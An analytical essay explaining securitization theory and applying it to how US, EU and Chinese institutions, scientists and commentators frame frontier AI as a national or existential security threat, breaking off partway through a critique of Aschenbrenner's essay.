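# Securitization theory and the framing of frontier AI as a national security threat

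## What securitization theory claims and where it came from

Securitization theory, from the field of international relations, explains how an issue comes to count as a matter of security. Its founders, among them the Danish scholar Ole Wæver and the British scholar Barry Buzan, worked at a peace research institute in Copenhagen and are known as the Copenhagen School. They held that a problem, however dangerous, becomes a security problem only when someone with standing presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value and others accept the claim. A government can then do things that people would not ordinarily allow.

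The word "securitization" comes from banking, where it means turning loans into tradable securities. According to *Securitization Theory* (Balzacq, 2011), a volume of essays on the approach, Wæver brought the word into the study of politics in 1989. Researchers have since applied the theory to migration, epidemics, terrorism and climate change, though it has caught on less in the United States than elsewhere, as Baele and Thomson note in a textbook chapter also titled *Securitization Theory*.

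### A quarrel about the word "security"

Wæver first set out the idea in a 1989 working paper, *Security, the Speech Act*. The Cold War was ending, and security scholars were arguing about what their field should cover. Traditionalists wanted to limit it to military force. Others wanted to include poverty, pollution and migration, which affect most people's safety more often than armies do. Wæver rejected two beliefs that he thought this second group had taken from the traditional view without question. One was that threats exist as security problems before anyone talks about them. The other was that more security is always better.

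Wæver sharpened the argument six years later in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995). People who wanted a wider security agenda, he wrote, kept adding issues to it without asking what purpose the agenda served. If security means everything that is good for people, it covers all of politics and no longer distinguishes security issues from other political issues. Because of its history, the word also suggests threat and defense and gives the state the leading role, which does not always help with problems such as environmental damage.

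Wæver argued that survival sets security apart from other issues. A threat that could end a state's existence as a sovereign unit comes before every other question, because a state that doesn't survive can't settle any of the others. He took this model from Clausewitz's account of war as a contest of wills in which each side has reason to use everything it has. The model doesn't depend on military means, so an economic or political challenge can have the same structure. Whoever calls such a challenge a security problem claims the same priority for it and the same freedom from ordinary limits.

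### Doing things with words

To explain how a word could have such an effect, Wæver turned to the philosopher J. L. Austin, whose 1955 lectures were published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*. Austin drew attention to sentences that it hardly makes sense to call true or false, because saying them performs an action. Saying "I do" at a wedding, for example, is part of getting married rather than a report of it. People also use words this way to leave a watch to a brother in a will, make a bet or name a ship. Austin called such utterances performatives, and the broader term for what people do in speaking is "speech act".

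Austin distinguished three acts that a single utterance can involve. Suppose a man runs into a village and shouts that the dam is about to burst. He utters words with a certain meaning (the locutionary act), and in doing so he warns the villagers (the illocutionary act). If the warning makes them run uphill, he has also got them to flee (the perlocutionary act). The warning is complete once the villagers understand it as a warning, even if they decide not to flee. Much of the later argument about securitization depends on the difference between the illocutionary and perlocutionary acts.

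Illocutionary acts depend on convention, so they can misfire. They require an accepted procedure, carried out in full by the right people in the right circumstances. A passer-by who breaks a bottle against a hull and shouts a name has not named the ship. Austin's readers call these requirements felicity conditions.

Wæver proposed that "security" works in this way. When a representative of the state applies the word to a development, he argued, the speaker moves it into a special category and claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it". The speaker appears to be describing the development but is mainly making that claim. The claim also suits people in power. Challenging a ruling elite, Wæver wrote, resembles playing a game against an opponent who can change the rules at will.

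Wæver's main case was Eastern Europe under communism, where governments tied public order to the survival of the system. Reformers had to keep their demands below the level at which the authorities would invoke "security" and crack down. Speakers who invoke security stake their authority on it, and the attempt can fail. Wæver read 1989 as such a failure. When the final crisis came, nobody in the ruling circles wanted to issue the call to order that had worked before. He thought economic decline mattered, but that the regimes had long lacked legitimacy and the change was that the elites themselves had stopped believing.

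### From ordinary politics to emergency

The 1995 essay treated security as the domain of the state and its elites. Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde broadened this view in *Security* (1998), which became the standard statement of the theory. They treated security as a particular type of politics that could appear in military, political, economic, societal or environmental affairs. They also counted lobbyists and pressure groups among the possible speakers and gave the listeners a formal role.

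The book places every issue somewhere on a range. A non-politicized issue is not a matter of public decision. A politicized issue is part of public policy, and officials debate it, make decisions about it and spend money on it under the usual rules. A securitized issue has moved beyond those rules because people accept it as a threat to survival that is too urgent for the usual process. Issues can move in either direction along the range. The number of deaths an issue causes does not determine its place. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, contrasts road deaths with terrorism. Traffic kills far more people each year, but most societies regard its toll as a fact of life, whereas governments have used terrorism since September 11, 2001 to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and war.

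An episode from England in 1678, retold by Balzacq, shows the parts of the process. Titus Oates, a perjurer, spread an invented story that Catholics were conspiring to murder King Charles II, put his Catholic brother on the throne and win the country back for their church. Oates was the *securitizing actor*, the person who makes the security claim. His story was a *securitizing move*, a public claim that something valued faces a threat to its survival and that this justifies breaking normal rules. The *referent object*, the thing said to face destruction and to have a right to survive, was the Protestant kingdom.

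The *audience* consists of those whose acceptance the actor needs before exceptional steps become legitimate or possible. Here it was Parliament and the courts, backed by much of Protestant society. They believed Oates and took *extraordinary measures*, steps that ordinary law or political practice would not allow. Courts condemned seven men to death for treason, largely on made-up evidence, and Parliament shut Catholics out of both houses. (The exclusion was an Act of Parliament, so a measure can be exceptional in content even when it is passed through the regular process.) Because the audience accepted the move, it became a *securitization*.

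Circumstances made Oates's plot easy to believe, though they were not evidence for it. Many people blamed Catholics for the 1666 Fire of London, Protestants dreaded a Catholic king, and Catholic France had recently invaded the Netherlands. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call circumstances that make a move more likely to succeed *facilitating conditions*. Some concern the act itself, which has to follow the grammar of a security claim by presenting a threat to survival and demanding urgent action. Others concern the social setting, above all whether the speaker holds a position from which people will take the claim seriously. These conditions are looser than Austin's felicity conditions, because a move that lacks one is only less likely to succeed, while a marriage that lacks a felicity condition is void.

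A few more terms complete the vocabulary:

- A *functional actor* affects the issue without making the security claim or being the thing in danger. If a government declares a poisoned river a threat to a region's survival, the factory upstream is a functional actor.
- *National securitization* has the nation as its referent object, as in 1678. *Macrosecuritization* works on a scale above the state, with a civilization or all of humanity in danger. Western leaders in the Cold War used this scale when they presented communism as a menace to the whole free world.
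- *Risk-based framing*, or riskification, treats a danger as something to manage continuously through precaution. A city that raises its sea wall a little every decade has no enemy and no emergency, and it suspends no rules.
- *Desecuritization* moves an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary politics, or keeps it there. Wæver's example was West Germany's policy of détente toward the East, discussed below.

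People often confuse a securitizing move with a securitization. Anyone can make a move, and most moves probably come to nothing. Buzan and his co-authors wrote that an issue "is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such", as quoted in *'Securitization' revisited* (2016), a review of the field by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka. The claim must resonate enough to make emergency measures possible to justify, but the government does not have to use them. A speech full of existential danger is therefore evidence only of a move. A harsh policy is not proof of securitization either, since it may have come about without anyone arguing that survival was at stake.

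The founders were vague about whose acceptance counts and how to recognize it. In 2003 Tony Blair obtained Parliament's agreement to invade Iraq without winning over the public, and scholars still disagree about what such cases show.

### Whether the threat is real, and why the founders wanted less security

The Popish Plot that Titus Oates alleged did not exist, but people were executed for it anyway. Securitization theory explains how a community comes to treat something as a matter of survival. It deliberately sets aside whether the threat is real, because true and false alarms can work in the same way. Calling a danger securitized does not mean it is imaginary, and some grave dangers are never securitized.

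Balzacq thinks the founders pushed this too far. He argues that some threats, such as typhoons, are "brute", meaning that nothing anyone says about them changes what they are. He also argues that an analyst who looks only at words will miss how outside events make people receptive to an alarm. That seems right, but it does little to weaken the theory, because we can accept that typhoons are real and still ask why one government responds to them with building codes and another with martial law.

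The exclusion also has a political point. If leaders help decide what counts as a threat, they are answerable for that decision as well as for how they respond.

This is why the founders prefer desecuritization. Wæver meant his slogan, "less security, more politics!", literally. In his usage, security means facing a grave threat with some response to it, and insecurity means facing one without a response. Both are worse than facing no such threat, when people do not think about their lives in terms of security at all. The aim should then be to move issues out of the security category, where leaders can cut debate short, and back into ordinary political bargaining.

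Détente was his model for how this happens. West German governments accepted the existing borders and regimes of the East in order to change them eventually. By removing things that Eastern rulers could plausibly call threats, they removed excuses for repression and made room for contact across the border. Wæver thought détente had softened the Eastern systems in ways that helped make 1989 possible, but he did not claim that it had brought them down.

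Baele and Thomson report that desecuritization took up more of the 1989 paper than securitization did. The preference for desecuritization was never absolute, and critics have argued that some dangers, such as climate change, are bad enough to deserve emergency treatment.

### Two readings of the theory

Wæver wrote in 1995 that uttering the word "security" is itself the act. Three years later, he and his co-authors wrote that nothing is securitized until an audience agrees. These claims are hard to reconcile. If the utterance securitizes an issue, the audience's agreement seems to add little, but if the agreement securitizes it, the utterance is only an attempt at persuasion. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka describe the resulting disagreement as being about whether the power lies in the word "security" itself or in its use by particular people in particular contexts.

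Balzacq named the two sides "philosophical" and "sociological," and the names have stuck. The philosophical view holds that the speech act itself changes the situation, much as a wedding vow does. The sociological view, which he prefers, treats securitization as something closer to a campaign. Speakers choose metaphors, play on memories and pick their moment, and the outcome depends on how much power they have and on what their listeners already fear. The audience forms during the process and can push back. Balzacq's central objection to the philosophical view draws on Austin's distinction between illocutionary acts and perlocutionary effects. Convincing people is a perlocutionary effect that no rule of language guarantees, so a theory that requires an audience's agreement cannot rest on the illocutionary act alone.

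He also argues that security problems can develop with very little speech. The European Union's databases on people who cross its borders sort travelers into categories and prompt police to trace them. Officials who run such a system daily spread an image of migrants as dangerous without a minister having to declare it.

Juha Vuori defends the philosophical side in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act* (2025). He argues that illocutionary acts change people's rights and duties toward one another, and that a securitizing move does this even when it fails to persuade. For example, after a prime minister has called a neighbor's troop movements a threat to the nation's survival, officials who do nothing have to explain why, whether or not the public is frightened. Vuori accepts that context matters, since every speech act needs hearers and a setting, but he worries that if context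 produces securitization, nobody is responsible for it. Contexts are also endlessly detailed, which makes cases hard to compare.

Balzacq has the stronger argument under the 1998 definition, because acceptance happens in people other than the speaker. But Vuori is right that the two kinds of effect require different evidence. The text of a speech can be enough to show that someone made a securitizing move, but to show that the move succeeded, a researcher has to look elsewhere, at votes, budgets, court rulings and opinion polls. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka point out that few scholars belong wholly to either camp, and Balzacq himself calls the two readings ideal types. Most case studies draw on both.

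## What makes a statement about AI a security claim

Researchers can often show from a text alone that someone made a securitizing move, as long as they know what to look for. Searching for the word "security" does not get them far. People use it when they talk about pensions, passwords and bonds, and a speaker can describe a threat to a nation's survival without saying it. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde described a kind of argument, and their description yields four questions to put to any statement about AI:

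1. What does the speaker say is in danger?
2. Does the speaker say that its survival is at stake?
3. Does the speaker claim that the matter comes before all others?
4. Does the speaker call for a break with normal rules?

A statement is a full securitizing move if it names something people value and the answer to each of the other three questions is yes. Speakers often leave part of the argument implied. For example, an American official who mentions "national security" may expect listeners to infer that the issue should take priority. An analyst can count an implied answer but should be able to point to the words that imply it. For many statements, the answer is yes to only one or two questions, and reporting which ones is more informative than forcing the statement into a category.

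### Three texts put to the test

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), a study of how American institutions talk about AI and security, quotes a short passage from the order that suits a line-by-line reading.

It opens with the requirement that AI "must be safe and secure". The requirement is about AI itself, with no mention yet of anything in danger, so an engineer could read it as a demand for sound software.

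In the next phrase, on the need to address "AI systems' most pressing security risks", AI is now the source of the danger. "Most pressing" ranks some of AI's risks above others, but not above unemployment or war.

Biden then lists "biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, and other national security dangers". The last phrase implies that the nation is a referent object. But he names fields in which harm could occur, without saying that the harm could threaten the country's survival.

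Biden ends the passage by saying that officials must do all this "while navigating AI's opacity and complexity", which is a reason for study and caution. He does not ask to suspend any rule. Elsewhere in the order, he requires developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that drug makers and the aviation industry have similar duties. They still see something exceptional in the passage, because Biden singles AI out from milder risks and ties it to national security. That seems fair, but the passage falls well short of claiming an emergency.

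The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Interim Report* (2019) comes closer. Congress had set up the commission to advise on AI and defense. Its chairs, Eric Schmidt and Robert Work, wrote that "America's role as the world's leading innovator is threatened", and the commissioners added that "the future of our national security and economy are at stake". The threat they described was to the country's lead, which a country can lose and still exist. They also wrote that the possible outcomes of AI range up to "existentially threatening", without saying whose existence they meant. They used strong language about priority, calling global leadership in AI "a national security priority" and its adoption "an urgent imperative", but they also set limits on the response. Measures to protect America's lead, they wrote, must preserve "free inquiry, free enterprise, and the free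 flow of ideas", and any American use of AI must respect the rule of law.

The third text is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in 2023. Its signatories wanted governments and the public to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", such as pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence clearly presents AI as a threat to survival, but it only partly claims priority for AI, since "alongside" puts it level with other dangers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the sentence as a threat-based security claim because it uses the word "extinction" and compares AI with nuclear war, a danger that has led governments to take exceptional measures before. The comparison may well make readers think of such measures, but the signatories did not request any.

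### Statements that sound like security claims

Some statements about danger belong to a different kind of politics, or to no politics at all. Imagine a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, that can find unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations. People could talk about it in several ways:

- *As a securitizing move.* The nation will not survive an attack with this model, nothing else before Congress matters as much, and the president must take over the company's computers without waiting for a court.
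- *As a risk.* Models like this make blackouts more likely over the coming years, so power companies should keep manual backups and developers should test each version before release.
- *As a matter for ordinary regulation.* The model helps engineers repair software and also helps criminals, so lawmakers should weigh the benefits against the costs and set license terms.
- *As commercial hype.* The model is so powerful that it frightened its own makers, and companies can subscribe from Monday.
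- *As a technical problem.* Engineers should fix the flaws and stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.

A salesman seeking customers may describe AI in words as alarming as those of a president seeking powers. They differ in what they ask of their listeners. A company can turn its hype into a securitizing move by using the same description to ask for an exemption from the law.

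Risk-based framing is the hardest of these to separate from a securitizing move, because both concern serious harm. *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) distinguishes the two by cause. A security threat causes harm directly, as an enemy army does, while a risk lies in the conditions that make harm possible, such as weak defenses or widespread access to a dangerous tool. People defend themselves against a threat, and they may accept secrecy and unchecked power if survival is at stake. They manage a risk by changing those conditions and adding margins of safety. Ordinary politics differs from both, because lawmakers can trade the issue off against other goods.

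Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use this distinction but call the precautionary kind "risk-based securitization". Corry argued that risk politics is not securitization, and his usage works better for AI. If routine testing and reporting count as securitization, nearly all AI policy does, and the term no longer distinguishes emergency politics from other policy.

Risk-based framing can still do harm. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that it can make insecurity feel permanent and encourage people to police themselves. With an emergency, people can at least demand that it end. In *Riskification and the production of threat*, Aanonsen and Augestad Knudsen compare a US government system for detecting network intrusions with parts of Prevent, a British counter-terrorism program, and describe calculating and profiling risk as the default way of governing security in both fields.

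### Counting the language of threat and risk

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied which of these vocabularies American institutions use. They collected twenty-five texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organizations, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They used text-labeling software to tag passages with thirty codes, such as "risk" and "adversary". They took the first codes from securitization theory and added others after an initial reading. Then they counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together.

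"Security" was the most common code (1,367 uses), followed by "risk" (1,135), "militarization" (575), "regulation" (457), "threat" (383) and "adversary" (255). "Regulation" occurred with "risk" 66 times but with "threat" only 7 times, which fits the idea of two vocabularies. Government documents differed sharply from one another. The table gives each code's share of a document's codings, where reported.

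| Code | Biden order (2023) | AI commission report | Congressional Research Service report (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% | 43.7% |
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% | – |
| Risk | 42.24% | – | – |
| Adversary | – | 5.5% | 6.21% |

Two texts fit neither vocabulary. In one, a 2024 speech on AI and sustainable development, Secretary of State Antony Blinken did not mention an enemy or a looming danger. Most of the scientific and technical texts presented AI as a danger to all of humanity.

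Two researchers at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded their study, think an institution's job shapes its language, so that defense bodies talk about threats and civilian departments about risks. They also consider whether the president's politics matter, since most of the threat-based documents came from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call this inconclusive, partly because a 2020 Trump order also reads more like risk management. They favor handling AI through risk-based and eventually ordinary policy.

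The percentages depend on a document's subject at least as much as on its argument. Congress told the commission to consider "national security and defense needs", so its members were bound to write about the military. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares background briefings for lawmakers, has by far the highest share of military codings. A briefing on military AI can describe weapons programs at length without claiming that the nation's survival depends on them.

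Counting also obscures who is asserting what, because a writer who denies that AI threatens human existence still has to use the vocabulary of existential threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells quote one such article. They report no figure for agreement between coders, so it is unclear whether another team would have tagged the passages the same way. Their close readings of particular passages are better evidence than the totals.

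It is also unclear which commission report they coded. They date it 2019 and list the *Interim Report* of November that year among their references, but they count 696 mentions of China in it. According to a library catalog, the *Interim Report* has 96 pages, the last 27 of them notes, so China would have to come up more than seven times a page on average. It comes up four times in the first eight numbered pages. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* (2021) has 751 pages, so 696 mentions would be a little under one a page. The *Final Report* is therefore the likelier source, though it could also be the interim report the commission published in October 2020.

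The commission's final report came out after Biden took office. If the study coded that version, one of its clearest threat-based documents falls outside Trump's term. This would be a weak counterexample to the argument about presidents, because the commission did most of its work while Trump was president.

### The same words in three governments

In the preprint *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared which words appear together in official texts from the United States, the European Union and China from 2023 to 2025, including the Biden order and the EU's AI Act. They wanted to explain why governments that all talk about "safety" and "risk" regulate AI so differently.

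Their program moves a window of fifteen words along each text and records which terms fall inside it together. For terms x and y, it scores the link with a measure called normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))] / (−log₂ P(x, y))

P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 1 means the two terms always occur together, 0 means they occur together as often as chance would predict, and −1 means they never occur together.

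In the European texts, the term closest to "safety" was "health" (0.517), as in the rules for machinery or medical devices. In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.383), then "reliability" (0.342), both engineering terms. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang also measured which terms had the best-connected neighbors. For the EU these concerned product certification, for the United States they were fields such as education and employment, and for China they concerned the labeling of AI-generated content. They conclude that the three governments use a shared vocabulary for different objects, which they call structural incommensurability. If they are right, an international agreement on "AI safety" could hide differences in what its signatories mean by the term.

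The American part of this finding is weakly supported. A word that occurs once falls into fifteen overlapping windows, and Guo and Zhang's figures give exactly fifteen windows each for "robustness" and "reliability". Each word therefore seems to occur only once in the American texts, so the claim that Americans understand AI safety as an engineering property may depend on one or two sentences. The European link is much firmer, since "health" occurs 83 times. By the same arithmetic, "stability" occurs about nine times in the Chinese texts, nearly always close to *anquan*.

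The choice of documents also matters. "Security" occurs only 25 times in these American texts, compared with 152 times for "risk". It was the most common code in Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's collection, which included reports on defense. Guo and Zhang do not list every document they used, so it is hard to say how much their selection affects their results.

Guo and Zhang also assume that all three governments have securitized AI, but their evidence does not establish it. Product certification and oversight of AI in hiring are ordinary regulation under the four questions, or risk-based framing at most. China is harder to judge because *anquan* can refer to reliable software or to the survival of the political order, and only reading the sentence shows which is meant. Jinghan Zeng had already applied the theory to China alone in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), two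 years before the earliest of Guo and Zhang's texts.

### Disasters that have not happened

The question about survival is hard to answer when a speaker describes a future catastrophe. *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) studied this problem in an earlier debate about computers. The 1998 book had dismissed the Pentagon's warnings about hackers as having no wider effect on other security issues. Hansen and Nissenbaum thought the intervening decade had proved this wrong.

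Hansen and Nissenbaum described cybersecurity as "computer security" plus "securitization". Computer scientists worried about bugs and break-ins. The issue became one of national security when speakers linked a broken network to things a society cannot do without. These speakers warned that hackers would bring down the power supply, the power failure would stop the banks and the trains, and the military would be unable to respond. Hansen and Nissenbaum called this pattern *hypersecuritization*, a term they borrowed from Buzan. The imagined disasters follow one another almost instantly, and no disaster on that scale had taken place.

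Most security claims rely on the past as well as the future. Cold War planners had never seen a nuclear exchange, but they could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Speakers on cybersecurity had no such event, so they borrowed one and warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". Hansen and Nissenbaum observed that skeptics could easily accuse these speakers of exaggerating, but that ignoring them also seemed reckless, because the predicted damage was so great and nobody could prove that the disaster would never come.

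Speakers also tend to scold their audience for complacency. A 1991 report by a US computer science board warned that terrorists might soon do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb" and that the country's luck would run out. It complained that few people outside the profession had ever experienced a computer security incident.

The AI commission's final report has the same features. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that Americans "have not yet grappled" with how profoundly AI would affect the economy and national security. In the executive summary, the commissioners wrote that "no comfortable historical reference" captured AI's impact on national security. People facing a new danger would have to say much the same, so these statements don't prove alarmism.

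Two other patterns from the cybersecurity debate apply to AI. Speakers make a remote catastrophe believable by connecting it to everyday trouble, as when a warning about national collapse begins with credit card fraud. A faked video of a politician can serve the same purpose in warnings about AI. Hansen and Nissenbaum also described *technification*, in which people treat an issue as a matter for experts and therefore politically neutral. A score on a test of dangerous capabilities can have this effect. Experts can report what the model did in the test, but how much danger to accept is a political decision.

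When a claim rests on a scenario, writing out each step makes it easier to check what evidence supports it. In the power station example, a model finds a flaw, an attacker uses it, the grid fails, the economy stops and the state can no longer defend itself. Testers may have excellent evidence for the first step, but there may be none for the last, which the claim about survival depends on.

### When the danger is real

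Hansen and Nissenbaum dropped the word "exaggerated" from Buzan's definition of hypersecuritization. They argued that calling a threat exaggerated assumes someone can measure the real one, and that people mostly apply the label to alarms that failed to convince. This is a reasonable rule for describing how a debate unfolds, but it is less satisfying when there is good evidence of the danger. The securitization scholar Rita Floyd, quoted in an article on E-International Relations, calls a threat objectively existential if an actor or a political order might not survive it, "regardless of whether anyone has realized this".

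The four questions still work for such threats, because they concern what a speaker claims. Evaluators who report that a frontier model can break into defended networks without human help have established what the model can do. A minister who adds that the nation's survival is at stake, that nothing else matters as much, and that the law must be set aside is making a securitizing move, even if all three claims are true.

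Many politicians have also described climate change, a well-documented danger, in the language of security, but Oels (2012) notes that the attempt failed by the Copenhagen School's standards because there was no evidence of undemocratic procedures or extraordinary measures. The 2007 digital attacks on Estonia are a closer parallel to AI. They hit public and private institutions after the government removed a Second World War memorial, and commentators called them the first war in cyberspace. NATO made protecting information systems a central part of its military modernization and backed a cyber defense center in Estonia. Hansen and Nissenbaum count the center, together with earlier American commissions and strategies, as evidence that cybersecurity was successfully securitized. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because none of these steps obviously broke a rule.

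Whether a threat is real matters more when an analyst is explaining why an audience accepted a claim. If legislators approve emergency powers after an alarming speech about test results, either the speech or the results themselves may have persuaded them. To find out which, a researcher could check whether opinion shifted before the speech, or look at legislators who saw the results but didn't hear the speech.

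Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that governments could require reports from AI developers without securitizing AI, but would probably have to securitize it to register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability. Proof that a model is dangerous is not enough to justify the more drastic option. Officials would also have to show that they could not repair the flaws, restrict access to the model or pass a law in time.

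## Whether the nation or humanity is said to be in danger

What a speaker says is in danger has the most influence on what they demand. Suppose an American laboratory finds that its newest model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. An official who fears for the nation will ask whether a rival state could build or steal such a model. She will want more money for American laboratories, tighter secrecy and a ban on selling advanced chips to the rival. An official who fears for humanity will worry about the model itself, whoever owns it. He will want laboratories everywhere to slow down, so he will want to tell the rival government what the Americans found, which the first official will see as giving secrets to an enemy.

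Neither official disputes the test result. They have different referent objects, and so one of them wants to win and the other wants restraint.

### Why nations hold attention better than humanity

Securitization scholars paid little attention to this difference of scale until Buzan and Wæver (2009) addressed it in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*. They wrote that the Copenhagen School had concentrated on the middle level of world politics, between individuals and the international system as a whole, where groups such as states form friendships and enmities. The school expected most securitization to happen at this level because groups of that size can easily present one another as threats. Someone who claims that a single person or the whole human race must survive has more trouble finding an audience. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that a clearly defined opponent also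 strengthens a group's sense of who it is, and humanity has no neighboring group to define itself against.

Nations also have a practical advantage, because a national government can use its budget and army to respond to a warning, and humanity has no comparable government.

For Buzan and Wæver, a macrosecuritization is large in scale and also gathers and orders smaller security claims around one central danger, as the Cold War did. Jacobsen, Wæver and Gad describe a local effect of this in *Greenland in Arctic Security*. The struggle between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, presented as a matter of the West's survival, led to an American air base at Thule, which limited Danish sovereignty over Greenland. The authorities forced the local Inughuit to move, which endangered their identity as a people and their hunters' income.

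A speaker can say that more than the nation is in danger and still ask listeners to defeat somebody, as in the Cold War, when each side had a human enemy. Other claims on the same scale, such as the warning that a nuclear war would destroy everyone, have no human enemy.

### Sears's ten cases

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, asked why states so rarely protect humanity as they protect themselves. *Existential security* (Sears, 2020) argued that security policy should take humankind as its referent object, and warned that treating dangers to all of humanity as national security matters could make them worse. In his dissertation, finished shortly before his death in March 2023, he looked for this pattern in history.

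He wanted to explain what he called macrosecuritization failure. It happens when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as a threat to humanity's existence and proposes extraordinary action to survive it, but states do too little to reduce or remove the danger.

Sears examined ten attempts. The four that had at least partial success concerned biological weapons, the spread of nuclear weapons, nuclear winter (the theory that smoke from burning cities would block out the sun) and the hole in the ozone layer. The other six were attempts to put atomic energy under international control, ban nuclear weapons, stop global warming, have governments treat the climate as an emergency, halt the loss of species, and deal with AI.

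Sears's explanation was great-power rivalry. In his dissertation's abstract, reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argues that the great powers jointly decide the outcome because no world government can speak or act for humanity. In a separate paper, he counted a state as a great power only if it could destroy humanity, which left the United States, Russia and China.

These governments hear competing accounts of whether humanity is in danger and states have to restrain themselves together, or the nation is in danger from its rivals. Sears named three conditions that affect which account prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence domestic groups have over the government and what they want from it, and what leaders believe about threats. An attempt to present the danger as one to humanity fails when these conditions favor the national account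 and, in his words, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

Atomic energy is an example of this. Some of the scientists who had worked on the bomb wanted an international body to control the technology, and the United States proposed one in the 1946 Baruch Plan. The Soviets would not give up building a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. Both governments saw the danger to humanity, but each was more afraid of being the one without the weapon.

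Sears studied three cases in detail: AI from 2014, atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, and the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972. He counted AI among the failures, but he made that judgment when few leaders had taken up the claim that it posed an existential risk. The British prime minister's office first acknowledged such a risk in May 2023, two months after his death.

Other scholars have questioned the cases Sears counts as successes. Belfield (2023), in the tribute *Nathan Sears*, asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should be one of them, since the Soviet Union cheated and ran the largest biological weapons program in history. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, argue that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. They also explain the failures differently from Sears. In a world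 of sovereign states, they argue, policy makers tend to "eternalize" such threats, treating them as permanent, which makes it hard to declare an emergency over them.

Lewis-Jones (2025) offers another explanation in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, which argues that states cling to nuclear deterrence partly because the routine gives them a stable sense of who they are. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a paper on the history of the bomb, emphasizes that when nuclear weapons were new, people did not agree that the weapons endangered all of humanity or called for extraordinary measures. The same may be true of AI.

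The larger difficulty for Sears is establishing cause and effect. Rival governments talk about national survival because they are rivals. If rivalry blocks agreement whatever anyone says, national framing is a result of the rivalry, and a better framing would change little. Agreement also came more easily when the great powers had to give up less. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, and the United States had already given up its biological weapons before it negotiated the ban. Ten cases are too few to separate these influences, so Sears gives good reason to worry about national framing but doesn't show how much of the failure it causes.

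### Warnings with and without an enemy

Many warnings about frontier AI are mainly about the danger to humanity. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction names no country or enemy, and people who compete with each other could sign it, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated its warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. Earlier that year, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked in an open letter whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The letter's signatories called for an immediate six-month pause in the training of AI systems, a far more specific demand than the Center's call to make reducing the risk of extinction a "global priority".

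The International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings of scientists from China and the West, issued statements in Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024. In one of them the signatories warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and wrote that technical research together with "a prudent international governance regime" could deal with most of the risks. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this macrosecuritization based on risk. It is macrosecuritization because the scientists describe a danger to humanity's survival, and it is risk-based in Corry's sense because they want governments to manage that danger through ordinary institutions.

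In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research and improve so quickly that they reach superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond those of any human. He thinks superintelligence would give the state that has it a decisive advantage, even against a nuclear-armed opponent. He expects the US government to eventually run the work through an effort he calls "the Project". Superintelligence, he wrote, "is a matter of national security, and the United States must win".

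Aschenbrenner does worry about losing control of these systems. He sums up his position in three principles. The first two are that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead, and the third is "We must not screw it up".

On the four questions, his essay comes closer to a full securitizing move than the Center's sentence. He describes a threat to survival, gives it priority over other issues and wants the state to do something it would not normally do. He names the "free world", a civilization rather than a nation, as the thing to protect. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells still class the essay as national securitization, because the United States stands in for the free world and the threat comes from rivals such as China. It could equally count as a macrosecuritization of the Cold War kind. Either label leads to much the same policy, since both involve an enemy.

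### The case against Aschenbrenner's framing

One critic has applied Sears's theory to the essay and concluded that it makes the catastrophe Aschenbrenner fears more likely. The argument has five premises:

1. *The essay presents the United States as the thing in danger.* The phrase "national security" appears 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. The nearest Aschenbrenner comes to making humanity the referent object is a line about a duty to the free world "and all of humanity", where humanity comes second.
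2. *It presents China as the danger.* Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to the risk that AI poses to humanity, while three refer to an "existential race" with China. The scenario that most keeps Aschenbrenner up at night is that China or another adversary steals the weights of an AI able to do AI research.
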